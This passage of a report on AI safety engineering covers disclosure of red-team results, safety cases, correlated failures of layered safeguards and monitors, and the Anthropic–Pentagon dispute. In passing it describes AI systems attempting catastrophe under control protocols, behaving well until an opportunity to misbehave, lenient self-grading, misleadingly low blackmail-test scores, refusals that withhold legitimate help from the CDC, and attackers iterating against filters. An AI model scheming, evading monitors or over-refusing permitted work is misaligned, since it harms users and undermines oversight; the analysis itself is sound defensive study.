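For misuse, developers can publish how often attacks succeed without publishing how to carry them out. OpenAI's card reports that an outside company's hidden-command attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts. A builder can use that figure to decide how far to trust a port's emailed notices, and it helps an attacker very little. Developers should share the commands that worked only with people who need them to fix the problem. Anthropic already vets organisations before giving them Mythos, and a developer could similarly vet the builders of safety-critical products, then give them more detailed results in confidence.

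The developer would have to pay for this extra work, and couldn't do it for every customer. It could start with the faults that matter in many products, such as missing a fact in a long document, and with products that could kill someone. A developer that publishes poor results may lose business to a rival that publishes none. Laws that require disclosure, such as the EU's AI Act, reduce that disadvantage because the rival has to comply too.

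## Can one safety case cover both the model and its use?

One safety case can cover both a model and its use, as long as somebody checks the assumptions that connect the two. The model developer, the system builder and the deployer each argue that their own part is safe, and the combined argument can be wrong even if each of them is right.

A hospital might use an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what the hospital found, what it did and which medicines it changed. A hospital doctor checks and signs each draft. If a draft doesn't mention that the hospital stopped a blood thinner, and the hospital doctor doesn't notice, the family doctor may keep prescribing it and the patient may bleed. The hospital needs an argument that this will be rare enough, and part of that argument concerns the assistant's underlying model, which another company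 trained.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals, and the company chooses how to meet them and must show that it has done so. This approach suits technologies that change faster than regulators can write detailed rules, which is part of its appeal for AI. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

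Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the three parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "doctors correct nearly all the errors that the assistant marks as doubtful". Evidence establishes facts, for instance through a trial in which doctors check drafts containing planted errors. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here that would mean explaining why doctors at the end of a night shift should do as well as doctors who knew they were being tested.

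Safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that links evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published frontier-model framework for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack.

Most people who draw safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which lays the case out as a tree. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, with the main claim at the top. A parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, such as taking each hazard in turn. Circles at the bottom point to the evidence, and ovals at the side hold assumptions. A folder symbol stands for a module, a complete argument drawn elsewhere, so a hospital's case can refer to the developer's argument without reproducing it.

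### The York group's four modules

Habli and colleagues, a group at the University of York that includes all three authors of the upstream and downstream paper, call their version the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Balanced means that safety doesn't come at an unjustified cost to other values, such as fairness. Integrated means that the technical and human sides of the argument connect, and grounded means that both rest on established safety practice. The argument has four modules:

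- The ethics argument covers the trade-offs between safety and other principles, and why the people affected, or their representatives, should accept them.
- The system safety argument covers the hazards of the whole system, including the people in it, and the controls on those hazards.
- The argument for the purpose-specific model covers a model that somebody has trained and tested for one job, and has to justify the choice of training and test data.
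- The argument for the general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, with evidence from evaluations, outside audits and attempts to break the safeguards.

A builder's changes to a model belong in the purpose-specific module. McDermid and colleagues put retrieval there, so the builder of the discharge assistant would have to justify the documents it gives the model as well as any fine-tuning.

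The modules have to refer to one another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors don't want it to recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The model's developers can penalise that recommendation in training. A reviewer should be able to trace the link between the danger to the patient and the penalty in either direction.

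Habli and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. Google DeepMind's threshold for helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, for example, presupposes a person with hostile aims and the necessary materials. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar argument about training on human feedback. Such training may make a model more reliable, but it can't by itself justify a claim of safety, because safety is a property of the whole system.

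A developer can still write its own safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows the setting a case covers to be very broad, such as a service that many people use in open-ended ways. A developer knows a good deal about that setting, including which filters it runs and who can get an account. It can therefore argue about the risk from strangers who want help with a weapon, but it doesn't know enough about a particular hospital to argue that its discharge summaries are safe.

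### What a builder can take from the developer's argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four ways for a developer to argue that its AI systems won't cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They compare these to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby (inability), in jail (control) or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). They expected developers to rely on arguments later in this list as models became more powerful.

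In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Testers choose harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, train the model to do them, and show that it still fails. A builder can rely on this argument for the harms the developer tested, as long as the builder's own tools and data don't supply the missing ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, in which the model also fails easier versions of the tasks. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the argument can be strong when nobody fully understands the model. Developers are also increasingly unable to use it for some of the most capable models, since Anthropic already treats several of its own as able to help with known weapons. The argument doesn't cover errors in discharge summaries either, because any model that can write a summary can make mistakes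 in it.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that monitoring, filters or other restrictions prevent that harm. A builder can rely on this argument only while those restrictions are working. If the filters run on the developer's servers, a hospital running a downloaded copy of the model doesn't have them.

A control argument can also depend on what the developer does after a near miss. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competently attempting to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 19 percent chance of detection, and that attempts continue until one succeeds or is detected. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. The true figure could be higher because an AI system may learn from undetected failures. A hospital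 that relies on such an argument needs a way to write discharge summaries without the assistant, because the developer's safety plan includes switching it off.

A builder would benefit most from a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer claims that the model could do harm but reliably behaves as intended. A discharge assistant benefits directly from a model that tells the truth and follows instructions. But the builder has to assume that the model will behave on the ward as it did in the developer's tests, and the experiments with fine-tuning, retrieval and tools give good reason to doubt that. Clymer and colleagues also worry about inputs too rare to appear in testing, and about models that behave well only until a good opportunity to misbehave arises. They recommend widening a model's use in stages, so that developers can notice more frequent failures before several coincide. The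 hospital could likewise start with one ward and check every draft against the patient's record before adding another ward.

In a deference argument, the developer relies on an AI adviser's judgement that the model is safe. The adviser has to be honest and at least as good a judge as the human experts. McDermid and colleagues call the idea "highly questionable", partly because the adviser and the model may have the same faults. Even a perfect adviser would help the hospital only with the question it had answered. If the developer asked whether the model could cause a catastrophe, the hospital would not learn from the answer whether the model leaves blood thinners out of letters.

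The developer may depend on the builder too. Clymer and colleagues say a developer might have to justify the assumption that companies with access to fine-tuning will follow the terms of service. A builder that breaks those terms could undermine the developer's safety case without the developer knowing.

### A safety case for discharge summaries

The main claim for the discharge assistant might be that it is acceptably safe for drafting discharge summaries on this hospital's adult medical wards, where a doctor checks and signs every draft. The table gives one claim for each module. All the figures are invented.

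| Module and author | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the hospital, with patients | The time that doctors save justifies the remaining risk, and no group of patients bears an unfair share of it | Doctors' working hours, error rates for different groups of patients, and the views of a patient panel |
| System safety: the hospital and the builder | Fewer than 50 in 100,000 signed summaries contain a serious medication error | A trial in which doctors check drafts with planted errors |
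| Purpose-specific model: the builder | No more than 1% of drafts contain such an error, and the assistant marks at least 95% of these errors as doubtful | A test on the hospital's past records |
| General-purpose model: the developer | The model can follow an instruction to mark statements it is unsure of | Evaluations on many kinds of document |

The link between the model and the system is the assumption that every mark the model makes appears on the doctor's screen. Suppose the trial shows that doctors miss 2 percent of marked errors and 60 percent of unmarked ones. If each faulty draft contains one serious error, the system claim is barely true.

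Now suppose that the hospital's records software deletes unusual symbols when it imports text, and that the marks are among them.

| Per 100,000 summaries | Marks reach the doctor | Software deletes the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious medication error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors with a mark on the doctor's screen | 950 | 0 |
| Marked errors that doctors miss | 19 | 0 |
| Unmarked errors that doctors miss | 30 | 600 |
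| Signed summaries with an error | 49 | 600 |

Patients now face about twelve times the risk that the hospital accepted. The real risk may be higher, because doctors who have learned to look for marks may read unmarked text less carefully.

A reviewer who checked each module separately would probably find nothing wrong. The developer tested the model's output, which included the marks. The builder read the drafts in its own test software, which displayed the marks. The hospital ran its trial on printed drafts with the marks in place. All three sets of results are correct, but nobody sent a draft through the finished system and checked what appeared on the ward.

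That test would take little work. The builder could feed in a hundred drafts with known marks and count how many marks reached the screen. The builder would have to repeat the test after every update, because a new version of the model might be better at spotting its own errors but mark them in a different format that the hospital's software deletes. The hospital's safety case would then fail even though the developer's claim about the model had become stronger.

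Even without a hidden gap, the whole case is less certain than any one of its parts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could give each claim a probability and combine them. If the main claim needs all four modules, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The hospital should therefore spend some of its effort on the least certain claim, probably the one about how well tired doctors check drafts.

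### Should the argument begin before the model exists?

Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for frontier models start too late. The developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe because the tests found no problem serious enough to block release. In aviation, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions that went into it, and testing is only one step in the argument for its safety.

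They want the case to cover the model's whole life, including choices developers make before and during training. These include whether to remove material about weapons from the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read. Their example, drawn in GSN, sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards for two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. Guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) already takes a similar approach, starting the safety case at the concept stage so that it can influence the design.

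The discharge assistant shows why it matters to start a safety case early. If the hospital had begun its case before choosing a design, it might have copied the list of medicines straight from its prescribing system and had the model write only the rest of the letter. That design would prevent many medication errors instead of relying on doctors to catch them. A team that starts the case after finishing the product is more likely to defend the design it has.

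Frontier safety researchers can answer that they have considered the rest of a model's life. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval if it doesn't. They also say that a developer may need to describe how it trained its models, and that their method could help decide whether to continue training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that in some fields the case begins before development and continues through the system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but find that it covers the earlier stages in too little detail.

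A better reply is that aircraft are a poor comparison. Engineers design a wing to carry a known load, whereas Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft does.

Feakins and colleagues are still right that the training history matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail score was misleading because the model had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and a reviewer who knew that would have had a reason to look further. With little effort, a developer could list the training choices that might have affected each result.

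### Do safety cases make people reason badly?

Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases for a different reason in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. He expects this bias to be worse at AI companies, because they would want the case to make them look good and very probably wouldn't stop if they couldn't make a convincing one. He would rather they published risk reports, which gather the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, interviews with staff and cases where the evidence can't rule out a risk.

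Greenblatt himself raises the obvious counterargument that the burden of proof should be on the developer. When evidence is scarce, being unable to show that a system is safe would seem like a reason to pause, but a developer that only has to report finding no compelling evidence of risk would seem to have permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that developers would write bad safety cases and that pointing this out wouldn't be enough to make anyone act. As a compromise, he proposes including a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

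A long risk report can still omit risks. Anthropic's first ran to 104 pages, and a commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found some risks missing from it. The commentary proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered" that would give reasons for leaving them out.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is describing a bad one. Bad safety cases are familiar to safety engineers, who call them "paper safety". The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, traces the loss partly to design changes from the 1960s onwards that created a risk of fuel touching pipes at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave was also scathing about the military's paperwork. The military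 had only required safety cases since 2002, but *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the consultancy Risktec, notes that industries with a longer history of safety cases have also struggled to do them well. So it would be optimistic to expect AI companies to avoid paper safety on their first attempts.

### The dispute over risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Risktec lists six principles for risk cases, including that they should be succinct, be "home-grown" and use few documents. In a statement called *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and its plans for "a new approach to Safety Cases". But the ministry did not adopt the new name, and according to Feakins and colleagues, it reviewed and rejected the risk case.

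Clymer and colleagues use the same term for a case that outside experts would write against the developer's safety case. A regulator would decide after hearing both the risk case and the safety case, which they compare to putting the AI system on trial. They argue that someone who reads only a safety case may not notice what the developer left out. They suggest that regulators fund the experts, so that at least as much skilled work goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

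McDermid and colleagues think this "might have considerable merit", given the uncertainty about advanced models, though they warn that existing regulators would have to change how they work. Feakins and colleagues are much less enthusiastic. They object that Clymer and colleagues gave the idea little detail, that defence authorities had already rejected it, and that its inventor meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Habli is an author of both papers, so the York group doesn't seem to have a settled view.

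The ministry's decision is weak evidence against the newer proposal. Haddon-Cave's risk case would have changed how the people responsible for an aircraft wrote about its dangers, whereas Clymer and colleagues propose a document written by outsiders whose job is to find fault. Their document would also meet part of Greenblatt's objection, because the outsiders would have no reason to persuade themselves that the model is safe.

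Its usefulness would depend on who wrote it and what they could examine. Weapons experts testing the developer's model would never see the deleted marks in the discharge summaries. But a hospital pharmacist and a software tester might find them in an afternoon, if the hospital let them trace a wrong dose from the patient's record to the family doctor's letter.

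## How much protection do safeguards at both levels give together?

Two safeguards can protect far better together than either does alone, as long as they fail in different cases. A developer's safeguard and a builder's often fail in the same cases because both tend to be language models, which make many of the same mistakes. A builder may gain more by pairing the model with something that works differently, such as a limit on speed or dose.

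Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor to schools. The developer of the tutor's model has trained it to refuse requests for help with poisons and explosives, and the company has added a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If each safeguard misses 1 harmful request in 100, the share that gets past both is 1 in 10,000 only if the safeguards fail independently.

### Layers of protection and what they share

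Engineers use the term "layers of protection" for separate safeguards against the same hazard, and "defence in depth" for relying on several of them. One aim is to avoid a single point of failure, a fault that can cause the hazard by itself. McDermid and colleagues name redundancy (having spares) and diversity (doing the same job in different ways) as two ways to do this. A second copy of the tutor's filter would help if a server crashed, but it would let through the same dangerous requests as the first.

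Engineers look for common mode failures, where safeguards fail in the same way at once, and common cause failures, where one event, such as a flood, disables several safeguards, even if each fails differently. The tutor could have either kind. If its model and filter were both trained on examples with hardly any Welsh, both might misjudge a request in Welsh. A settings error that marked pupils as teachers might switch off the filter and let the model answer more freely.

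McDermid and colleagues regard training data as the most obvious concern, because two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They have the same concern when a builder adapts one general-purpose model to serve as both the product and its safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, makes the general point that defence in depth relies on its layers being independent.

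### The arithmetic of shared failures

Reliability engineers allow for shared failures with a number called the beta factor, written here as b. It is the fraction of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that defeats the other one too. If each safeguard misses a fraction p of harmful requests, the fraction that gets past both is about

b·p + ((1 − b)·p)²

The first term is the rate of shared failures, and the second is the rate of requests that happen to defeat the two safeguards for separate reasons. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so about 1 request in 925 gets through both safeguards.

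| Failures that are shared | Each safeguard misses 1 in 100 | Each safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 9,920 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the safeguards failed independently, making both ten times better would make the pair a hundred times better. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, the pair gets only about eleven times better, because nearly everything that gets past both is a shared failure, and those become only ten times rarer. Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness to the original pair would hardly help, lowering the failure rate from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000.

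A crude safeguard can therefore add more protection than an accurate one. Suppose the company could add either a second language-model filter, which misses 1 in 100 but shares half its failures with the model, or a word list that misses 1 in 10 for unrelated reasons. With the filter, 1 request in 199 would get through, compared with 1 in 1,000 with the word list. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should often favour techniques that fail differently from the others, even if those techniques fail more often.

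Real safeguards rarely have equal miss rates. For two safeguards that see the same inputs, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated. When the miss rates are small and equal, ρ has nearly the same effect as b, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 917. Whatever the correlation, the pair can't miss more often than the better safeguard does alone.

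### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that it may become harder to find an independent check as models improve.

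Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, but people disagreed about some items, so a few of these errors may be debatable.

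Testing safeguards in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of the models failed on the same 5.2 percent. The estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together was about 2.3 percent. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

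Buying the second model from another company may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than within one family (0.26 against 0.36). But pairs from different families both accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from one family (8.9 percent of the time against 9.8 percent). With another method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their family.

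One reason for shared errors is that some tasks are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, and their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated this with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Out of a million tests, 429 made at least two of the 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

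Combining safeguards can still be worthwhile when they share some failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting can also do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Most safety systems avoid that problem by letting any one safeguard block a request, so bad filters can't outvote a good one.

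A model may be better paired with a person than with another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But a person who fails for different reasons than a model can still fail often, as the Kenyan clinicians did when they failed to catch more than half of the harmful advice.

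### Do filters catch what the model lets through?

The tutor's filter matters only when the model would answer a dangerous request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven such filters, called monitors, on 647 harmful requests, with each set to flag 1 percent of ordinary requests. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 had the largest gap, flagging 26 percent of refused requests but 4 percent of answered ones.

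Three of the monitors read the protected model's internal activity instead of the text. They had wider gaps than most of the text filters, presumably because they inherited the model's misjudgements. When Karne let either of two monitors block a request and held false alarms at 1 percent, no pair did better than the best single monitor. Retraining one filter worked much better, raising its catch rate on answered requests from 24 to 89 percent, but the retrained filter also flagged more harmless requests that contained alarming words.

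A filter's overall score can hide this problem. Suppose the tutor receives 100,000 harmful requests and the model answers 1,000 of them. If the filter misses 1 percent of the refused requests and 10 percent of the answered ones, its overall miss rate is about 1.1 percent. A builder who assumed that the model and the filter fail independently would expect about 11 harmful answers to get past the filter, but the real number is 100. The builder can only find this out by testing the filter on requests that this model answers.

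Filters can also share weaknesses with each other. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that filters trained on similar data shared a weakness that filters trained on a different kind of data largely lacked. Two products with different names may therefore provide protection closer to one layer than two, so a builder has reason to ask what data each was trained on.

The overlap can be greater still when a model checks its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that ten models tended to judge their own work more leniently when it appeared earlier in the same conversation. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated working code above faulty code was 0.99 in a new conversation, but between 0.89 and 0.92 when the code appeared earlier in the same one. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Asking for the rating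 in a new conversation is an easy improvement, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### Why attackers make it worse

These rates are all averages over a set of requests, but an attacker looks for the requests that both safeguards miss. If 1 in 925 harmful requests got through, even someone who sent 1,000 at random would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent if the safeguards were independent. A real attacker would learn from each failure and do better. Once one request works, the attacker can send it again or publish it, so the average is no longer a good measure of the danger.

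*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that testing seven safeguards separately did not predict how well they protected a model from an attacker when combined. The company should therefore test the tutor's refusals and its filter together.

### Why a conventional limit can be the better partner

A safeguard that isn't a language model should be less likely to make the same mistakes as one that is. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions that an AI agent should not take, such as deleting a company's database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

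| Pair of safeguards | Each one's miss rate | Expected joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Measured by the beta factor, the two language models shared nearly half their failures. The rules were less accurate than the second language model, but the pair that included the rules missed only a quarter as many dangerous actions as the pair of language models. The failures of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company.

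This is good evidence for mixing methods, but not for relying on fixed rules everywhere. The rules' makers had tuned them on many of the test actions, and the rules missed 52.9 percent of 87 actions from an area they weren't written for. Adding more rules cut their overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three language models together had missed. Yang also couldn't establish that the rules and the models were independent, and nobody in the test was trying to get around them.

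Rules that match patterns in text are a rough way to judge what an action will do, so it is often better to measure the behaviour itself. Intrinsic safeguards, such as refusal training, work inside the model, while extrinsic safeguards act on behaviour that can be measured from outside it, such as a drone's position or a drug's dose.

People often call both kinds of safeguard "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) examines whether that term is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI risks. McDermid and colleagues, who helped write the white paper, recommend a hierarchy of controls so that safety doesn't depend on any single control. The traditional workplace safety hierarchy has five steps, ordered from most to least dependable. The table applies these steps to three AI systems, with illustrative details.

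| Step | Delivery drone | Triage chatbot | Sepsis treatment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Fly only where there are no people below | Never tell a patient to stay at home | Leave drugs that raise blood pressure out of its recommendations |
| Substitute something safer | Use a lighter drone | Replace free conversation with a fixed questionnaire | Choose only from a published treatment protocol |
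| Engineer a limit | The flight controller refuses to enter airport airspace | Software shows the emergency number if a patient enters a very low oxygen reading | Software blocks a drug that raises blood pressure if the pressure is already high |
| Set rules for people | A pilot watches each flight | A nurse reviews the advice within an hour | A doctor confirms each recommendation |
| Protect the person exposed | Ground crew wear helmets | The patient gets a follow-up call | A bedside alarm sounds if the pressure rises too far |

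The engineered limits for the drone and the sepsis tool, like the syringe pump's dose limit, are simple enough to test thoroughly. They also work whether the model's bad instruction came from a hallucination, a training fault or an attacker. Suppose the drone's model tries to enter airport airspace on 1 flight in 100, and the flight controller would fail to stop it on 1 flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about 1 flight in a million enters the airspace. Even if they overlap completely, the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000.

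A limit and the model can still fail for the same reason, as with the pump whose dose limits came from the AI's drug list. If the drone's model and its flight controller get their position from the same satellite receiver, one wrong reading can make both fail. Adding a separate receiver may improve safety more than a better model would.

The triage chatbot is harder to protect this way. A limit on oxygen readings helps only patients who own an oximeter and type in the number. Someone having a heart attack might write only that their arm feels strange, which software can't check against a numeric limit.

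### When there is nothing to measure

The chemistry tutor's problem is harder because instructions for making a poison have no speed or pressure to limit, and the same sentence can be homework in one conversation and dangerous in another. The safeguard has to judge what the text means, and in practice it is often another language model that makes some of the same mistakes.

The company can still set limits outside the conversation, such as suspending an account after ten blocked requests. If 1 harmful request in 925 gets through, ten random attempts have about a 1 percent chance of success. Suspension should work better in a school, which issues the accounts, than on a public website where anyone can open another. It wouldn't stop a pupil who had found a working request online and needed to send it only once. To remove more of the hazard, the company could restrict the tutor to explaining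 approved experiments, but pupils would lose some useful answers.

Other controls can still prevent harm after the information has got out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes controls on the materials needed for an attack in its account of defence in depth, but warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself. A supplier who won't sell a dangerous chemical to a teenager complements the tutor's filter, because wording that got past the filter has no effect on the supplier. But some harmful information can be used without any materials. If a chatbot gives a violent man his former partner's new address, there may be no later control to stop him from using it.

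## When do the two levels work against each other?

The two levels work against each other when the developer's protections, which must cover every user, make one customer's product less useful, reliable or private. Meeting a customer's needs can also weaken those protections. Either side may do less because it relies on the other, although there is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Refusals that withhold legitimate help

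In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

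Both sides had reasonable interests. An agency that fights epidemics has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic has to assume that a few of the people who ask the same questions want to start an epidemic.

Even with an accurate filter, most blocked requests will be harmless, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a filter receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and blocks 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the rest. It will block 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones will come from virologists, toxicologists and poison centres, whose everyday questions look most like an attacker's.

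The 85 percent cut in Fable 5's biology blocks suggests a similar imbalance, since Anthropic presumably judged that most of the previously blocked requests were safe to answer. But that figure doesn't measure the share of legitimate requests the filter had blocked, which is what a customer would want to know.

Software security has the same problem, because finding a flaw is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new Mythos model for defensive security work. The company briefed senior officials at several government agencies before letting anyone outside it use Mythos, and later gave government partners access too.

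Such vetted-access programmes base access on who is asking, because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic varies the model, the filters and the contract by user. It released Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, exempts vetted researchers from some biology blocks, and gave the Pentagon terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

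Vetting suits large organisations better than two-person laboratories, which may need the same help but have less to show a developer. It also checks the customer rather than the individual user. A developer that approves a hospital knows nothing about its 3,000 employees, any of whom might ask about poisons for private reasons. The hospital can control such use through staff logins, so the developer could reasonably require such controls before loosening its filters.

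Builders also need a plan for the refusals that remain. If a poison centre's assistant declines to answer, the doctor needs the right page of a reference book or a toxicologist's phone number, and the software can supply either without using the model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can see the developer's continuing influence over a model as a hazard in itself. The Pentagon made this argument for excluding Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026.

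American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without a person deciding. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

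In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It feared that surveillance with Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

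The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions in December, but only if the Pentagon phoned the company for permission when it needed one. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

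On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its technology. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security and compels it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Formal supply chain risk designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

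The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. The day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Parloff reports in Lawfare that Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

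| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk under the law in question | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
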